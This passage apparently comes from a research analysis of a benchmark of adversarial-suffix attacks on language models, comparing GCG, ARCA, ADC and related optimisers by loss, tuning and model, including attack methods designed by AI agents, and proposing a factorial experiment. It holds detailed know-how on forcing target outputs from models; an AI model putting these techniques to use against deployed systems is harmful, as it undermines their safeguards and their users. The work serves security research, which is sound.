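The formula in *Claudini* sums the losses of the ten target tokens, but the reported values only make sense as averages per token. A model that gave every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 11.9 per token, or 119 for the whole target, but even the weakest method in the benchmark averages only 17.8. The table lists average losses over the five models before any tuning.

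| What the search does | Method | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Searches one position at a time | AutoPrompt | 9.24 |
| | Universal Adversarial Triggers | 8.23 |
| | ARCA | 7.11 |
| Samples swaps from all positions | GCG | 4.43 |
| Filters positions and makes several random swaps | MAGIC | 5.18 |
| Merges the best single swaps | MC-GCG | 3.88 |
| Averages gradients over steps | MAC | 3.85 |
| Ranks tokens by direction first | TAO | 3.26 |
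| Rescales gradients inside the model | LSGM-GCG | 3.23 |
| Tests tokens in strict order, with a distance penalty | Faster-GCG | about 10.8 |
| Uses no gradient | PRS | 12.33 |
| | RAILS | 13.01 |

The largest gap within coordinate descent is between searching one position and searching all of them. GCG's average loss is 2.7 to 4.8 lower than those of the three single-position methods. At equal settings, AutoPrompt uses as many forward passes per step as GCG, so its higher loss can't be due to needing more compute per step. The gap supports the third prediction on targets unrelated to refusals and agrees with the exact-string results of Zou and colleagues.

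The methods that keep GCG's search over all positions and change one other part differ much less. MC-GCG and MAC improve on GCG by a little over half a point, and TAO and LSGM-GCG by 1.2 points. Their standard deviation across targets on one model is mostly between 1 and 2.5. If each model had ten held-out targets with a standard deviation of 1.6, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.3. The gaps for MC-GCG and MAC would then be less than two standard errors, and those for TAO and LSGM-GCG almost four. Every method faces the same kind of target, so comparing them target by target could be more precise.

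The benchmark cites the 2024 version of Faster-GCG, so the method's poor result there is probably weak evidence about the 2026 revision, which uses random draws again.

PRS and RAILS finished with losses above 11.8, the average that uniform guessing would give on these five models, so they left the target less likely than if tokens were chosen at random. In earlier experiments, random candidates did nearly as well as gradient-chosen ones. The gap here is much larger, but PRS and RAILS differ from GCG in more than the missing gradient. If the benchmark kept RAILS's modified loss, for example, the search would have worked on one wrong token at a time while the benchmark scored all ten. GCG with random shortlists would have been a better test of how much the gradient helps.

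### How much the ranking depends on the model

An average over five models hides some reversals:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Adversarial Triggers | 12.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| ARCA | 12.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| GCG | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| MC-GCG | 6.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| MAC | 6.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
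| LSGM-GCG | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Mask-GCG | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 12.3 | 2.0 |

ARCA has a lower loss than GCG on both Gemma models and a far higher one on the other three, so tests on Gemma alone would make searching one position at a time look better. Searching this way probably doesn't explain ARCA's advantage on Gemma, although the earlier calculations suggest it can be efficient when gains are similar everywhere. Universal Adversarial Triggers also searches one position at a time, and it did much worse than GCG on the Gemma models. ARCA may instead benefit from averaging the gradient over several random tokens at the chosen position. Tuned MAC, which averages gradients over steps, also did well on Gemma-7B, with a loss of 2.4 against 3.6 for tuned GCG. This is only weak evidence that averaging explains ARCA's result, because averaging over substitutions and averaging over steps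 reduce different kinds of error.

A method's result on one model can determine its place in the table. Mask-GCG's average of 5.62 is worse than GCG's, but without Gemma-7B it would be 3.9, better than GCG's 4.3. *Claudini* also ranks the methods on each model separately and takes the median rank, which reduces the effect of a poor result on a single model.

Losses are lowest on Gemma-2-2B for nearly every method. The fixed compute budget allows about 1 million forward passes on a model with 2 billion parameters, 3.5 times as many as on one with 7 billion. GCG therefore takes roughly 1,900 steps on the smaller model and 555 on the larger one. Because of this difference, the results can't show whether smaller models are easier to attack or whether the losses are lower because the search ran for longer.

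### The effect of tuning

The benchmark used Optuna, a program that proposes new settings based on earlier results, to find out how much the settings matter. Each of 25 methods got 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the 12 best configurations were then tested on held-out targets for all five models.

| Method | Original settings | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 | −1.17 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 | −0.68 |
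| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 | −1.11 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 | +0.20 |
| LSGM-GCG | 3.23 | 2.97 | −0.26 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 | +1.56 |

Tuning GCG lowered its loss as much as switching to TAO would have, and twice as much as adding MC-GCG's merges or MAC's averaging. A tuned method compared with default GCG could therefore show a gain of more than a point without having a better selection rule. For this reason, *Claudini* recommends comparing new attacks with tuned baselines.

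Tuning on one model can also make a method worse elsewhere:

| Model | GCG | Tuned GCG | ADC | Tuned ADC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 8.62 | 5.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 6.63 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 4.25 | 7.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 5.74 |

GCG's new settings helped on all five models, although Optuna tuned them on only one. ADC's new settings helped on Qwen but hurt on the other four, so its tuned average does not show how well ADC could do with settings chosen for each model. ADC's settings may transfer less well because its learning rate has to suit the size of a model's gradients. GCG uses the gradient only to rank tokens, so its shortlists would stay the same if every gradient value doubled.

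Choosing the best of 100 trials also exaggerates the gain on the targets used for tuning. On Qwen, the tuned version of LSGM-GCG reached a loss of 1.70 on those targets and 2.45 on new ones. The untuned version's loss rose only from 3.78 to 4.02, so most of the tuned version's extra increase is probably due to overfitting.

### Why the best methods use a continuous relaxation

Methods designed by AI agents have the lowest average losses in the benchmark. The first agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and could read, combine and modify the published attacks. Their best methods for random targets build on adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), from *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), and don't use coordinate descent.

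ADC gives every vocabulary token a weight at each position, with the weights at a position adding up to 1, and moves all the weights a small distance against the gradient. The weights must eventually be converted back into real tokens, and picking the heaviest token at each position at the end can change the input so much that most of the progress is lost. ADC therefore limits how many tokens may have a non-zero weight and tightens the limit as the model predicts more of the target correctly. Once the model predicts every target token, each position has only one token left, so the conversion changes almost nothing.

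The two-token example from the theory of discrete search shows why fractional weights can help. A search restricted to improving swaps could not leave the suffix aa, while fractional weights led to the best suffix, bb, without any increase in loss. ADC also computes far more gradients than GCG with the same compute. GCG computes one gradient per step and spends more than 99 per cent of its operations on other work, so it computes about 555 gradients in a run on a 7-billion-parameter model. ADC can compute about 95,000, or about 9,500 for each of ten copies run in parallel from different starting points.

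These advantages alone are not enough to beat GCG. With their original settings, ADC averaged 4.47 and PGD, which also optimises fractional tokens, averaged 4.44, both level with GCG. The agents' intermediate versions suggest what was missing. The table gives their losses on the training targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, using the best settings the agents found for each version.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
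| GCG with restarts, averaged gradients, LSGM and shrinking blocks | 5.24 |
| GCG with averaged gradients and LSGM | 4.15 |
| PGD with LSGM | 8.66 |
| ADC with a rescaled loss | 9.11 |
| ADC with LSGM | 0.54 |
| ADC with LSGM and a rescaled loss | 0.12 |

LSGM, the change to how gradients pass through the model's layers, made the decisive difference to ADC's loss. It lowered GCG's loss by much less. GCG compensates for a poor gradient by measuring the true losses of hundreds of swaps, while ADC follows the gradient directly and should therefore gain more from a better one. This explanation is incomplete, because PGD also follows the gradient and still performed poorly with LSGM. A separate run with a different AI model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination of ADC and LSGM. On new targets for Qwen, the two runs reached losses of 0.26 and 0.24, compared with 2.24 for the best tuned published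 method.

The results on other models are weaker. On Llama-2-7B, the AI-designed methods ended with losses above 4, no better than untuned GCG and worse than tuned GCG, which reached 3.05. The agents also put much more work into ADC, trying 46 variants of the final combination that differed only in their settings, but just one variant of each GCG version in the table. More work on coordinate descent might have narrowed the gap.

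Results from a task outside adversarial attacks support the idea that relaxation can do better than swaps. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a language model's exact input from its output. They tested 1,000 random inputs of each length from one to ten tokens on TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They tuned every method and gave GCG and ARCA about as much computing time as their own method, SODA, which optimises fractional tokens.

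| Method | Exact recovery from the next-token scores | Exact recovery from 25 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

SODA's advantage is large when the search must match the complete scores for the next token, which usually identify a single input. It shrinks to two percentage points when the search must match 25 tokens of text, which many inputs can produce. Relaxation explains only part of SODA's success. Without SODA's gradual shrinking of the weights, periodic resets of the optimiser and change to the usual step-size formula, the same relaxation recovered 23.4 per cent of inputs, about twice as many as GCG but far below the full method's 79.5 per cent. Skapars and colleagues attribute this smaller advantage over GCG to gradients computed at fractional inputs, which seem to guide the search better than gradients at real tokens.

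GCG and ARCA recovered similar numbers of complete inputs, but GCG placed 29.1 per cent of individual tokens correctly, compared with 15.9 per cent for ARCA. Counting only complete recoveries can hide a difference between selection rules.

### What the benchmark can't show

Random targets test only the optimiser, so the ranking may not carry over to refusals. A model with safety training may need only a small push to begin a compliant sentence that is already plausible, while ten random tokens are implausible at every position. A method may also reach a low loss on random tokens and still fail against a model that begins to comply and then refuses.

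The losses are also too high for either suffix to force the target in practice. At a loss of 4.43 per token, the chance of producing all ten tokens is about 6 in 10²⁰, and at 3.26 it is about 7 in 10¹⁵. At 0.26 it is about 7 per cent. These figures use average losses, and individual targets can be much easier, but they show that a one-point difference in loss affects success only if the search gets close enough to the target. Among methods that never get close, a lower loss is evidence of faster progress, and perhaps of success with a larger budget.

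Finally, the methods differ in more than their selection rule. ARCA combines single-position search with averaged gradients, and MAGIC both filters positions and changes several tokens. Each method also has its own batch size and shortlist length. The difference between AutoPrompt and GCG is one of the few that mostly reflects a single choice.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several choices, could separate them. A suitable design would cross four factors within one program:

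| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Positions searched | One at random; one in a reshuffled order; all |
| Source of candidates | Random tokens; ordinary gradient; LSGM gradient |
| Candidates per step | 64; 512 |
| Acceptance | Always the best candidate; only an improvement |

This gives 36 combinations. All would share the same targets, starting suffixes, token filters and loss. For each model, every combination would get the same number of tuning trials on a separate set of targets. Merging swaps requires several positions, so researchers would have to test it separately within the searches that cover the whole suffix.

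With 20 targets on each of five models, the experiment would take 3,600 runs. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second finishes a run in about four minutes, so the total would be about 250 GPU-hours. Tuning each combination with 20 trials on five targets per model would add about 1,250 GPU-hours. Each option for the positions would appear in 1,200 runs, far more than in any published ablation. The experiment would also show how the choices interact, such as whether gradients matter more with 64 candidates than with 512.

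If the program saved the loss and the total operations used so far after every step, the same runs would give rankings at both equal steps and equal compute. The sixth prediction would fail if the two rankings agreed even between batches of 64 and 512. Repeating the best and worst combinations on ordinary sentences and counting exact matches would then show whether a lower loss on random tokens leads to more success on text that a model might plausibly write.
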